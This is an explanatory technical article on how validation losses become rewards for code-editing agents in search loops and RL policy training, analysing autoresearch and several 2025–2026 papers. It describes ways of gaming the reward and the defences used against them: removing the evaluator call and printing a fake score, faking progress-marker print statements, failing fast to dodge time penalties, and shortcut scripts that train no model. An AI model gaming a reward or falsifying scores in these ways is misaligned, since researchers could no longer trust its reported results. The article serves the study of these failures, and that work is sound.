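# Reinforcement learning from validation-based rewards for code-editing agents: what the reward measures and how it can be gamed

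## What is a validation-based reward, and how does an agent that edits code learn from it?

A validation-based reward is a score for a machine-learning experiment, based on the error a freshly trained model makes on data kept out of its training. Here, a language model proposes the experiment by editing a training script. Running the changed script trains a small model, and a separate piece of code measures that model's error. The reward is higher when the error is lower, and it is used to steer the language model.

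Researchers use such a score in two ways. In a *search loop*, a language model proposes edits, and the loop keeps those that improve the score. The model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) stay fixed. In *policy training*, reinforcement learning uses the score to adjust the weights so that highly rewarded edits become more likely. The model being trained is usually called the *policy*. Both set-ups need an *evaluator*, the code and data that compute the score. The evaluator is called frozen if the agent cannot change it.

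### Validation loss and bits per byte

Machine-learning developers fit a model's weights to training data and compare versions of the model by their error on separate validation data. When a developer picks the best of a hundred versions this way, its validation error tends to be lower than its error on new data. Careful projects therefore set aside a third portion from the same source, the *holdout*, which neither the agent nor the loop ever uses.

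For a language model, the error is the cross-entropy loss. The model reads text as tokens, pieces that are often a few characters long, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The *validation loss* is the average loss over the validation text, measured in nats.

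In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one of their test environments from a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible. Entrants must reach a validation loss of 3.28 nats per token, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens is about 1 in 27.

A loss per token depends on how much text each token covers, so two models with different tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) are hard to compare. *Bits per byte* removes the problem by dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

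$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i}{\ln 2 \cdot \sum_i b_i}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$ in nats, $b_i$ is that token's length in bytes, and the factor $\ln 2$ turns nats into bits.

A loss of 3.28 nats per token is 4.73 bits per token (3.28 / 0.693), or about 1.05 bits per byte if tokens average 4.5 bytes. If a second tokeniser split the same text into 3-byte tokens, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss of only 2.19 nats per token, because each token carries less text, but its loss would still be 1.05 bits per byte. Measuring loss in bits per byte therefore prevents an agent from cutting its loss by a third just by changing the tokeniser.

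### One cycle of autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, published *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a very small version of the whole arrangement. It gives a coding agent a working language-model training setup on a single GPU and lets the agent experiment overnight. The setup has three main files. The agent may not modify `prepare.py`, which downloads the data, trains the tokeniser and contains the evaluation code. It may change anything in `train.py`, which holds the model, the optimiser and the training loop. The third file, `program.md`, contains plain-language instructions that a human writes.

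The agent first runs the script unchanged to get a baseline. After that, each cycle goes like this:

1. The agent reads the current script and the log of earlier experiments, picks a change, edits `train.py` and commits the edit to version control.
2. The script trains a model for five minutes of wall-clock time, not counting startup and compilation.
3. The evaluation function computes bits per byte on a fixed amount of validation text, about 21 million tokens.
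4. If the number is below the best so far, the commit stays and the next edit builds on it. If not, or if the script crashes, the agent reverts to the previous best.

Five-minute runs allow about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The fixed time limit saves money and also affects which changes improve the score. A larger model takes longer over each step and so gets fewer steps. A change to the architecture therefore improves the score only if its benefit outweighs any lost steps within five minutes on that particular GPU. Karpathy accepts that this makes scores from different machines not comparable.

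*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a third-party course page, collects the figures from the first public sessions. In one session on a single H100 GPU, validation bits per byte fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 over 126 experiments and about ten and a half hours. The loop kept 23 changes, discarded 102 and recorded one crash. The largest gains came from fairly ordinary changes, such as halving the batch size, increasing the layers from eight to nine at about the same width, and raising the learning rate of the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors). An earlier session had reached 0.9773 in 89 experiments. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a longer run of 700 experiments in two days, which yielded 20 improvements that also sped up the training of a somewhat larger model.

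A fall of 0.028 is a reduction of just under 3 percent. This fall is in the *in-loop metric*, which was also used to select which edits to keep, and the basic setup has no holdout to check it against.

Autoresearch is a search loop that doesn't update the agent's weights, so the language model that proposes the 126th edit is identical to the one that proposed the first. Any off-the-shelf coding agent can be used. What is learned overnight is stored only in the edited script and in the log that the agent rereads before each attempt. The only weights that change are those of the small model that `train.py` trains, and each experiment trains that model from scratch. The procedure is a form of hill-climbing, since it keeps one current best script, tries small changes to it, and never moves to a worse one.

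### Changing the agent's weights

*AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) rewrites the same cycle as a reinforcement-learning problem. The *state* is the current script, the history of experiments and some diagnostics such as memory use. The *action* is a diff, the insertions and deletions that turn the current script into the next one. The *reward* comes from the change in validation bits per byte. The formulation is useful, but the paper's reported results deserve little weight because it describes fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights Anthropic does not release, and its starting score is 2.847 bits per byte on a benchmark where autoresearch starts near 1.0.

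Training a policy on such a reward takes four steps. Sample a batch of edits from the policy. Run each one and record its reward. Subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward a typical edit would get. Then adjust the weights so that edits above the baseline become more probable and edits below it less so. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the standard estimate of the direction in which to move the weights:

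$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ takes action $a_i$ (here, the $i$-th sampled edit) in state $s_i$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the action more probable. The *advantage* $A_i$, in the simplest case the reward minus the baseline, sets the size and sign of the step along that direction. The sum is divided by $N$ to average over the edits in the batch.

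The formula doesn't use the derivative of the reward, so the method works here even though a training run returns only a number, with no information about how that number would change if the edit were slightly different. The policy only has to compute the probability of its own edit.

Suppose a policy proposes four edits to the training script of an image classifier, and the resulting validation accuracies are 90, 92, 93 and 85 percent. If the reward is raw accuracy, all four rewards are positive, so the update raises the probability of every edit, even the worst, and the useful signal is the small difference between the increases. Subtracting the mean of 90 as a baseline changes the rewards to 0, +2, +3 and −5, so the update leaves the first edit alone, favours the next two and discourages the last. A baseline that does not depend on the action reduces the noise in the update without changing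 its average direction.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from Schulman and colleagues, is a common refinement of this recipe in the literature on language models. It takes several gradient steps on the same batch of samples. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, it tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the favoured direction, moving it further no longer improves the objective.

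Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops PPO's value model, a second network that learns to estimate the baseline and is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

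In the example above, GRPO would assign the four edits advantages of 0, +0.65, +0.97 and −1.62. In its basic form, it gives every token of an output the same advantage. If an edit has one good line and nine useless ones, GRPO therefore reinforces all ten, and only further sampling can distinguish the good line from the others.

GRPO takes a lot of compute when each sample is a training run. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt than PPO, because an output's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other outputs for the same prompt. For their language-model pretraining task, Si and colleagues sampled 128 ideas at a time and ran each on eight GPUs, so each batch occupied 1,024 GPUs. Their policy wrote the ideas in plain language and another model turned them into code, but training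 updated only the policy's weights.

The same group also ran a search loop in the same environment, using fixed models that saw earlier ideas and their scores in the prompt. Search and policy training have different goals, even with the same evaluator. A search loop keeps the best edit it has found and produces a script. Policy training raises the *expected* reward, which is an average over everything the policy might propose, and a higher average does not guarantee a better best edit. It produces a changed model that could then be used on a different script.

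### The precedent in neural architecture search

Rewarding a network with another network's validation score is older than language-model agents. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small recurrent network, the controller, to design image classifiers. The controller described a classifier one choice at a time. The system trained that classifier for 50 epochs (passes through the data), then applied a simple transformation to its accuracy on validation images to get the reward. After each batch of results, the system updated the controller's weights, so this was policy training. It used REINFORCE, an early form of the policy gradient above, with a moving average of past accuracies as the baseline.

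Zoph and Le used 45,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, to train the classifiers and the other 5,000 to compute the reward. They used the test images only once, at the end, on the network with the best validation result. The search trained 12,800 architectures, using 800 GPUs at a time, and the best design reached a test error of 3.65 percent, slightly better than the 3.74 percent of the previous best network of a similar type. The controller's own 39-layer design had an error of 4.47 percent, and Zoph and Le achieved the rest of the gain by widening every layer themselves. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, credits their paper with starting the modern wave of architecture search. Later systems of this kind replaced REINFORCE with PPO.

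The controller chose from preset options and could not write code. In the simplest version, it chose each layer's filter height, filter width and number of filters from four options each, plus the connections between layers. The optimiser and the rest of the training procedure stayed the same. Designers of such search spaces tended to fill them with good options. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), which tried to evolve whole learning algorithms from basic operations, observed that advanced methods often barely beat random choice on the usual search spaces.

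An agent that edits code freely can make changes outside a predefined set of options, such as replacing the optimiser, rewriting the attention mechanism or altering the order of training. It also starts with a language model's existing knowledge of these methods, whereas Zoph and Le's controller started from random weights. Kahn reports that Karpathy dismissed the older technique as "such a weak version of this".

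One direct test gave less favorable results. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran search loops on the autoresearch task, starting from about 0.991 bits per byte, with 24 hours of GPU training and three repeats for each method. No method used reinforcement learning to change a proposer's weights.

| What proposed the changes | What it could change | Best bits per byte (mean of three) |
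|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model | 14 listed settings | 0.9904 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | any code in the script | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | any code in the script | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical optimiser with no language model | 14 listed settings | 0.9768 |

Freedom to edit code clearly helped the open model. But a conventional optimiser that could change only 14 settings matched the strongest code-editing agent in the comparison, within the run-to-run spread of 0.002 to 0.003. On this script, with the models of early 2026, tuning a fixed list of settings could still achieve a large part of the improvement available from a day's search.

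Free-form editing also introduced two problems that were mostly absent when agents chose from a menu. First, many edits don't run, so it is worth tracking the *execution rate*, the share of proposals that return a valid score. Zoph and Le had avoided most such failures with a few repair rules for badly connected layers. Second, free-form edits can reach parts of the system that menu choices cannot, including the part that produces the score.

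### Proxy and target

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of the autoresearch pattern to its reward, which it calls "scalar and unambiguous" because the validation loss either went down or did not. The number is unambiguous, but what it stands for is less settled. A researcher who runs such a loop usually has a different *target*, a training method that gives better models, perhaps at a larger scale and on other text. Validation loss after a five-minute run is a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for that target. Si and colleagues also use the word "proxy" for the reward in their pretraining task.

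*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. This can happen without any attempt to cheat. If the proxy and the target agree on most ordinary edits but disagree on a few, a process that searches for high scores will find those few. For example, the loop will keep an edit that speeds up the first five minutes of training but hurts training on the fifth day.

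*Gaming the reward*, or reward hacking, is the narrower problem of an agent raising the reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure. Autoresearch allows a very simple version of this. The evaluation function is in the frozen file, but the editable script calls it and prints the result that the agent reads. An edit that removed the call and printed 0.90 would beat every real experiment in the log without improving the model.

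*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a search loop run by several agents and names this same trick of printing a better score. The system guards against it by measuring all scores outside the code that the agents can edit. For its language-model task, it also checks for edits that touch the evaluator or the program that reads its output.

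## How is a validation loss turned into a reward?

A designer has to settle three things before using a validation loss to train a policy. The reward has to rise as the loss falls. An edit that crashes returns no loss, so the designer has to choose a value for it. Some experiments also take much longer than others, and the loss does not record this, so the designer has to decide whether to account for it.

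Four published designs for policy training handle these points differently. Si and colleagues take the reciprocal of the loss. Jain and colleagues reward improvement over the best score so far. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, use the task's own score and give failed scripts partial credit. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, subtract a penalty for the time a script takes.

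| Design | Reward if the run returns a score | Reward if it fails | Treatment of running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 1 / loss | 0 | fixed at 25 minutes |
| Jain and colleagues | best score so far − new score | a penalty | fixed limit, weak runs stopped early |
| Yang and colleagues | task score | −10, plus 0.1 for each step completed | weights the gradient |
| Tian and Yang | score − rate × time | −10 − rate × time limit | charged in the reward |

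### The reciprocal, and the price of a crash

Si and colleagues adapted the GPT-2 speed contest, but rewarding speed directly would have let running times vary widely from one edit to the next. They therefore fixed the training time at 25 minutes and used

$$R = \begin{cases} 1/L & \text{if the run returns a validation loss } L \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

The unmodified script reaches a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. The lowest loss in the paper is 3.141, which gives a reward of 0.318. A search loop with Claude Opus 4.5, which used the same reward to rank its ideas, found that loss, and the trained policy did not reach it. The best edit therefore gains only 0.011 over changing nothing, while an edit that would have matched the baseline loses 0.307 if it crashes, about 27 times as much.

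Take an edit that would reach 3.141 but crashes with probability $p$. Its expected reward is $(1-p)/3.141$. A dull edit that leaves the loss at 3.255 and always runs earns $1/3.255$. The two are equal when

$$p = 1 - \frac{3.141}{3.255} \approx 0.035$$

Under this reward, an edit breaks even when the crash risk it adds equals the fraction by which it cuts the loss. An edit expected to lower the loss by 1 percent is therefore worth trying only if it adds less than about 1 percentage point to the risk of failure, and a 3.5 percent chance of crashing cancels the best improvement in the paper.

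That calculation assumes that the dull edit never fails. If it sometimes does, the better edit has to run at least 96.5 percent as often as the dull one. Execution rates vary by much more than that, for reasons that can have little to do with the idea. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for its own ideas on this task, 90 percent of them ran, compared with 78 percent when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. At baseline-level losses, that 12-point difference changes the expected reward by 0.037, more than three times the reward gap between the baseline and the best edit. Because the policy writes only the idea, its reward depends heavily on the skill of the model that writes the code.

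The policy update preserves this imbalance. Suppose that in a group of 128 ideas, a fifth crash, one matches the record of 3.141, and the rest score about the same as the baseline. GRPO then gives advantages of roughly −2.0 for a crash, +0.50 for a near-baseline edit and +0.59 for the record. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't help, because it rescales all three by the same factor. The update therefore pushes the policy strongly away from crashes but reinforces the record only slightly more than a near-baseline edit. In practice, the policy drifted towards simple edits that reliably run.

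The reciprocal also gives bad models a fairly high reward. A model that guesses evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a loss of 10.8, so its reward is 0.092, or 30 percent of the baseline's. The policy gains a lot from getting any script to finish and only a little from each improvement after that.

None of this follows from using a reciprocal as such. It follows from putting the crash at zero when working scripts sit near 0.3. For any reward, the break-even crash risk is

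$$p^* = \frac{r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{safe}}}{r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{crash}}}$$

where $r_{\text{good}}$ is the reward for the ambitious edit if it runs, $r_{\text{safe}}$ the reward for the dull one and $r_{\text{crash}}$ the reward for a failure. The designer controls the denominator. Subtracting the baseline's 0.307 from every successful run, and leaving crashes at 0, would make $r_{\text{crash}}$ equal to $r_{\text{safe}}$ and raise $p^*$ to 100 percent. No risk of crashing would then put the policy off an edit that might help. But an edit that made the loss slightly worse would earn less than one that crashed, and a policy that seldom improves on the baseline would do best by writing code that doesn't run. So the value of a crash needs to be low enough to teach working code and high enough to leave room for risk. Si and colleagues do not report trying other values.

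### Improvement on the best score so far

In AutoResearch-RL, Jain and colleagues turn autoresearch's rule for keeping an edit into a reward. If $b_t$ is the validation bits per byte of experiment $t$ and $b^*_{t-1}$ is the lowest value before it, the main term of the reward is

$$r_t = b^*_{t-1} - b_t$$

When the record stands at 0.980, an edit that scores 0.978 earns 0.002 and one that scores 0.985 earns −0.005.

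This improves on the reciprocal because resubmitting the current best script gets no reward, whereas the reciprocal gives 0.307 every time the baseline is submitted. The rewards for record-setting edits also add up to the total fall in the score over a session, which is what the researcher wants.

The choice between $b^*_{t-1} - b_t$ and $-b_t$ as the reward matters less once training subtracts a baseline. If the policy samples several edits from the same state, $b^*_{t-1}$ is the same for all of them and cancels when the algorithm subtracts their mean reward. GRPO would therefore give a group of successful runs the same advantages under either reward. In PPO, the state includes the history of scores, so the value model can learn to make much the same correction.

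The size of the failure penalty still matters because the improvements can be very small. In the autoresearch session with 126 experiments, the 23 edits that the loop kept lowered the score by 0.028 in total, an average of 0.0012 each. A failure penalty of 1 would outweigh about 800 improvements of that size.

The rest of the framework is conventional. The system stops unpromising runs before the time limit, adds a bonus for novelty, and updates the policy with PPO. This is a reasonable description of how one could train a policy on autoresearch, but the written specification is inconsistent in several places, and some of the inconsistencies would change what a policy learned.

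The most serious fault is the sign of the reward. In Definition 1 the reward falls when the score improves, but in Algorithm 1 it rises. Jain and colleagues surely meant the version in Algorithm 1, but a reader who implemented Definition 1 would train an agent to make models worse. The novelty bonus has a similar fault. It should encourage the policy to try new edits, but the paper's formula gives a larger bonus to edits that resemble old ones.

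The pseudocode has three more problems in how it hands out rewards:

- It sets the best score to infinity at the start, so the first script that runs earns an infinite reward. Running the unmodified script first, as autoresearch does, would avoid this.
- It assigns a penalty to a run that the system stops early, and a later line overwrites that penalty.
- It assigns a penalty to an edit with a syntax error and then skips to the next iteration before the PPO update, so the penalty never reaches the weights.

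If the paper's description is taken literally, the policy would learn nothing from its syntax errors, and early stopping would not be penalized. These are small mistakes of the kind that show up within minutes of running the code. The paper doesn't link to its own code, so we can't check the text against it.

Several of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Its formula for how much early stopping speeds up the search gives a factor of about 1.5, but the paper states 1.35. The abstract mentions roughly 300 overnight iterations, but the results list 101. At autoresearch's pace, 300 iterations would take 25 hours, which is longer than overnight.

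The paper also proves that the best score so far converges. The algorithm replaces this score only with a lower one, and the score can't fall below zero, so it would converge even if the agent made random edits. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that the policy improves or that the resulting script is good.

The remaining evidence is the reported fall from 2.847 to 2.681 bits per byte, or 5.8 percent. The comparison without reinforcement learning uses GPT-4o, while the paper describes training Claude Sonnet 4, so a gap between the two could come from the training or from the difference between the models. The formula is worth keeping as a design, but the scores are not evidence that it works.

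### Partial credit for scripts that fail

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model that was much more likely to produce broken code than the models above. They chose 12 tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark made from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. On each task, the untrained model could produce at least one valid entry. The model wrote a short plan and a complete script or, in half the prompts, a revision of an earlier script. A grader then scored the script's predictions on held-out labels. Strictly speaking, this is a test-set reward, since the same grader supplied the reward and the scores in the final results.

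Writing $s$ for the task score and $k$ for the number of steps that a failed script completed, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the grader accepts the submission} \\ -10 + 0.1\,k & \text{otherwise, with } k \text{ from 0 to 7} \end{cases}$$

Partial credit is needed because policy gradient updates depend on differences between rewards. If all 128 scripts in a batch fail and earn −10, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are near zero and the policy hardly changes. With partial credit, a script that loads its data before failing earns −9.8, while one that fails when importing its libraries earns −10, so rewards can differ even when every script fails. On an image task where loading the data was difficult, one training run never produced a valid script, and Yang and colleagues saw this happen more often without partial credit.

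A second copy of Qwen2.5-3B, whose weights stay fixed, inserts up to seven print statements into the code to track how far the script gets. The statements mark when the script has imported its packages, loaded the data, defined a model, computed a training loss, trained the model, computed a test loss and predicted the test labels. The system runs the script and searches the terminal output for the printed messages. If the policy inserted the statements itself, it could learn to print all seven messages without completing any of the steps.

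Using a fixed model doesn't fully prevent that, because the policy can still write the same phrases into its own code. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) explain in the conference version of their paper that the difference in reward size is a second defence. All seven phrases together add 0.7 to the reward, while a valid submission earns around 10 more than a failed one. A policy that had learned to fake the phrases would still gain far more by producing real predictions.

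The scheme assumes that valid scores lie roughly between −1 and 1, which isn't always true. On tasks where a lower score is better, the reward is the score with its sign reversed, and some of those scores have no upper limit. On one task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B reached a log loss of 11.48 inside a search program called AIDE. That would give a reward of −11.48, less than a script gets for failing immediately. Yang and colleagues saw no significant difference when they rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so the problem may have done little harm in practice. A policy that starts out producing valid but terrible models could still learn to prefer scripts that fail.

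The partial credit also doesn't solve one of the problems that motivated it. On a task of picking out the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment, an earlier policy had settled on a script that trained no model and only compared words in the test text. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sparse feedback. Partial credit can help a policy find working scripts that do train a model, but the reward for a valid script is just its task score, so a shortcut with the same score is rewarded equally.

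By the break-even formula, this reward penalizes risk much more heavily than the reciprocal does. In a competition to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, a plain logistic regression scores 0.64 and a random forest 0.65. Even if a random forest script that crashed earned all seven partial credits, the break-even crash risk would be $0.01 / (0.65 + 9.3)$, or about one in a thousand. Such a heavy penalty may be sensible for a 3-billion-parameter model that mostly needs to learn to write working scripts. In ablations, adding partial credit to plain PPO improved the best solutions by 22 percent. The same scale would be a poor fit for a strong model, because its crashes come mainly from ambitious edits.

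### Correcting for slow scripts

In one training run on the pizza task, Yang and colleagues saw the average running time fall sharply. The policy settled on logistic regressions that finished in under a second, although slower methods scored higher.

Their explanation is that the training system collects fast scripts more often. Suppose that the policy is equally likely to write a script that takes 10 seconds and one that takes 100. By their approximation, a period of 1,000 seconds yields 50 samples of the fast script and 5 of the slow one, so the fast script contributes ten times as much to the update. Multiplying each sample's gradient by its running time $\Delta t$ cancels the difference:

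$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \cdot A(s,a)\right]$$

In practice they divide $\Delta t$ by the batch average so that the steps don't become too large.

The approximation doesn't suit every system. If each worker finished one script before drawing the next, then over a long period the workers would complete as many slow scripts as fast ones, and there would be no bias to correct. This system is biased because it launches more scripts than it needs for a batch and updates the policy as soon as enough have finished, which leaves out the slowest. Giving extra weight to the slow scripts that do make it into the batch can compensate for the missing ones on average, but not for a method so slow that it never finishes in time.

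The weight makes the update for a slow script larger in both directions, raising the script's probability more if it does better than expected and lowering it more if it does worse. The reward itself stays the same, so the weight corrects the learning rule without favoring slow code. The effect was modest. The policy found gradient-boosting solutions that it missed without the weight, and the best scores were 3.85 percent higher on average than with plain PPO, but the average running time still fell during training.

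### Charging for time

Tian and Yang, whose second member also led the work on partial credit, make time part of the reward. They argue that an agent should earn as much as possible per unit of time, so the quantity to maximise is the total reward over many attempts divided by the total time those attempts take. Their reward for a single attempt is

$$\tilde r = r - \hat\rho\,\delta$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $\delta$ is the running time and $\hat\rho$ is an estimate of the going rate, the reward that good use of a second would bring. The charge is an opportunity cost: a script that runs for 100 seconds has to beat what the agent could have earned elsewhere in those 100 seconds.

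The right rate depends on the best policy, which training is meant to find. The Dinkelbach iteration, an old method from fractional programming, handles this by alternating between estimating the rate and finding the best policy for that rate. A simulated test from the paper, with four options, makes the steps easy to follow. Each of the last four columns shows the options' values after deducting a given amount per unit of time, with the highest value in bold.

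| Option | Reward | Time | Charge 0 | Charge 0.300 | Charge 0.475 | Charge 0.500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, highest reward | 0.90 | 3.0 | **0.90** | 0.00 | −0.53 | −0.60 |
| Near-best decoy | 0.57 | 1.2 | 0.57 | **0.21** | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Best rate | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | **0.03** | **0.00** |
| Fast but weak | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.09 |

With no penalty for time, the slow option has the highest value, and it yields 0.90 / 3.0 = 0.300 per unit of time. With a penalty of 0.300, the decoy has the highest value and yields 0.475. With a penalty of 0.475, the third option has the highest value and yields 0.500. With a penalty of 0.500, the third option still has the highest value, which is now exactly zero, so the rate has stopped changing and the search ends.

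Dividing each reward by its time, though simpler, can favor the wrong option when the agent faces several kinds of task. In another simulated case, a slow option gives a reward of 1.80 in 2 units of time and a fast one gives 1.00 in 1 unit. The fast option has the better ratio, 1.00 against 0.90. But if the agent's other tasks yield only 0.5 per unit of time, subtracting that rate for the time used leaves 0.80 for the slow option and 0.50 for the fast one. Choosing the fast option frees one unit of time, which would yield 0.5 on other tasks, but gives up 0.80 in reward.

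Tian and Yang can't list all the options when they train a language model, so they estimate the rate from recent attempts. They fit a probability distribution to the rewards and times, draw a thousand simulated batches from it and use the 95th percentile of the resulting rates. The policy is Qwen3.5-4B, another small open model, trained with PPO. The system also stores earlier scripts and puts the best ones into the next prompts, so it combines policy training with an element of a search loop.

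#### The fail-fast problem

Unlike the other designs, a time penalty favors scripts that fail early over scripts that fail late. If a failed script receives a reward of 0, its total after the penalty is $-\hat\rho\,\delta$, which is highest when the script fails on its first line and the run time $\delta$ is as short as possible.

Suppose the going rate is 0.01 per second. An honest script that scores 0.80 after 100 seconds gets a reward of 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20. A script that crashes immediately counts as taking 0.1 seconds, the minimum in this system, so it gets −0.001, a higher reward. Tian and Yang write that such a script dominates every honest attempt. This is slightly too strong, because an honest attempt that scored more per second than the going rate would get a positive reward. But few attempts would, because the rate is a high percentile of the agent's score per second.

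Their fix has two parts. A failed script pays for the full time limit, however quickly it failed, and it receives a further penalty of −10:

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} s - \hat\rho\,\delta & \text{valid} \\ -10 - \hat\rho\,\delta_{\max} & \text{invalid} \end{cases}$$

On most tasks the limit $\delta_{\max}$ is 600 seconds. In the example, the crash now gets −10 − 6 = −16. The worst possible valid script, which uses all 600 seconds and scores 0, gets −6.

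The −10 penalty alone would not keep every valid script above every failed one. At a time penalty of 0.02 per second, a valid script that scored 0.80 in 600 seconds would get −11.2, while a script that crashed quickly would get about −10 if it were penalized only for the time it used. Penalizing failed scripts for the full time limit keeps them below every valid script, whatever the per-second rate, because no valid script can have a larger time penalty. The −10 then adds a margin.

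That ordering also requires valid scores to have a floor, which is a problem when log loss can grow without limit. For the 7 of their 22 MLE-Bench tasks where a lower score is better, Tian and Yang avoid this problem by using a reward that always lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of entries on the competition's leaderboard that the submission beats, with half credit for ties. The drawback is that a better loss earns nothing extra if it still falls between the same two human entries.

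#### The same reward on a language-model task

Tian and Yang also return to the GPT-2 speed contest, and there the ordinary reward is built directly from the validation loss $L$:

$$r = \begin{cases} (10 - L) + 5 + 100\,\min(3.28 - L,\ 0.03) & L \le 3.28 \\ \max(0,\ 10 - L) & L > 3.28 \\ -10 & \text{invalid} \end{cases}$$

The time penalty is subtracted from this as before, with a limit of 1,500 seconds. A script that tampers with the validation data or with how often validation runs counts as invalid, so it receives the same penalty as a crash.

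The same reduction in loss can raise the reward by very different amounts, depending on the starting loss. Lowering the loss from 3.281 to 3.279 crosses the target and raises the reward by 5.1. Between 3.28 and 3.25, each reduction of 0.001 adds about 0.1. Below 3.25 the bonus stops growing, so lowering the loss from 3.25 to 3.141, the best loss from the earlier search, would add only 0.109, about as much as a 0.001 reduction between 3.28 and 3.25.

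The bonus changes how much crash risk an edit can justify. Moving the loss from 3.27 to 3.26 raises the reward from 12.73 to 13.74, and a crash gives −10, so the edit is worth making if its crash risk is below about 4 percent. The time penalty lowers that threshold somewhat. Under the reciprocal, the same improvement would justify a risk of only 0.3 percent. Below 3.25, outside the range that matters in the contest, another step of 0.01 justifies only 0.04 percent.

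Tian and Yang estimate the reward rate from $10 - L$ alone, leaving out the bonuses. If the bonuses counted, every script that crossed the target would increase the per-second penalty for all the others.

A second policy, trained for comparison, used a reward closer to the contest's objective: the negative of the running time, plus 20 seconds for each 0.001 that the loss fell below the target, down to a loss of 3.25. The policy with the time penalty reached lower losses within the same time budget. But the two rewards also differ in the crossing bonus, the slope below the target and the penalty for failure, so the language-model experiment can't isolate the effect of the time penalty. The MLE-Bench comparison is cleaner because both policies use the same scores and the same −10, and only the time penalty differs.

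#### What saved time is worth

The two treatments of time favor different scripts. In the pizza competition, a logistic regression scored 0.64 in under a second. One of the better scripts after training, a random forest with a search over its settings, scored 0.66 in 115 seconds. Yang and colleagues regard the logistic regression as a trap, and their weighting gives a sample of the forest over a hundred times as much influence on the update. A time penalty would instead favor the logistic regression. The forest's extra 0.02 would justify 114 more seconds only if that time could otherwise yield less than 0.0002 per second, and the logistic regression alone yields at least 0.64 per second.

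Which is correct depends on how the agent uses the time it saves. A reward rate adds up the rewards of all attempts, so 115 runs of the same logistic regression earn a total reward of about 74, while one run of the forest earns 0.66. Adding them up makes sense if each result is useful on its own. But a researcher who wants one good model keeps only the best result, so the 114 repeats are worth nothing.

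Rewarding only improvement on the best score so far avoids this fault, because a repeat earns zero. Tian and Yang do this in part on MLE-Bench by giving a valid script a bonus of 0.5 if it beats everything in the store, which is large relative to scores between 0 and 1. However, the bonus is left out of the reward rate used to set the time penalty, so the penalty still reflects what repeats can earn. None of the four designs bases its time penalty on the rate at which the agent improves on the best score.

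## What does one validation score measure?

A validation loss usually comes from a single training run. It depends on the training recipe (the model design, the optimiser and their settings), but also on how fast the code runs, how long it runs, which random numbers it draws and which text the evaluator uses. For a script $c$, the score in bits per byte is roughly

$$b = f_c(v_c T) + \varepsilon_{\text{seed}} + \varepsilon_{\text{val}}$$

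Here $T$ is the time budget, and $v_c$ is the number of training steps the script runs per second on a given machine. $f_c(n)$ is the average loss the recipe reaches in a run of $n$ steps. $\varepsilon_{\text{seed}}$ is the random variation in a single run, and $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$ is the error from using one sample of validation text.

### Five minutes on one machine

A short time limit favours recipes that learn quickly at the start. Suppose a run of $t$ minutes ends at $0.95 + 0.10/\sqrt{t}$ bits per byte with recipe A and at $0.90 + 0.25/\sqrt{t}$ with recipe B. After five minutes, A is at 0.995 and B is at 1.012, so autoresearch would keep A. B would do better in any run longer than nine minutes, and its result would be 0.03 lower than A's after an hour.

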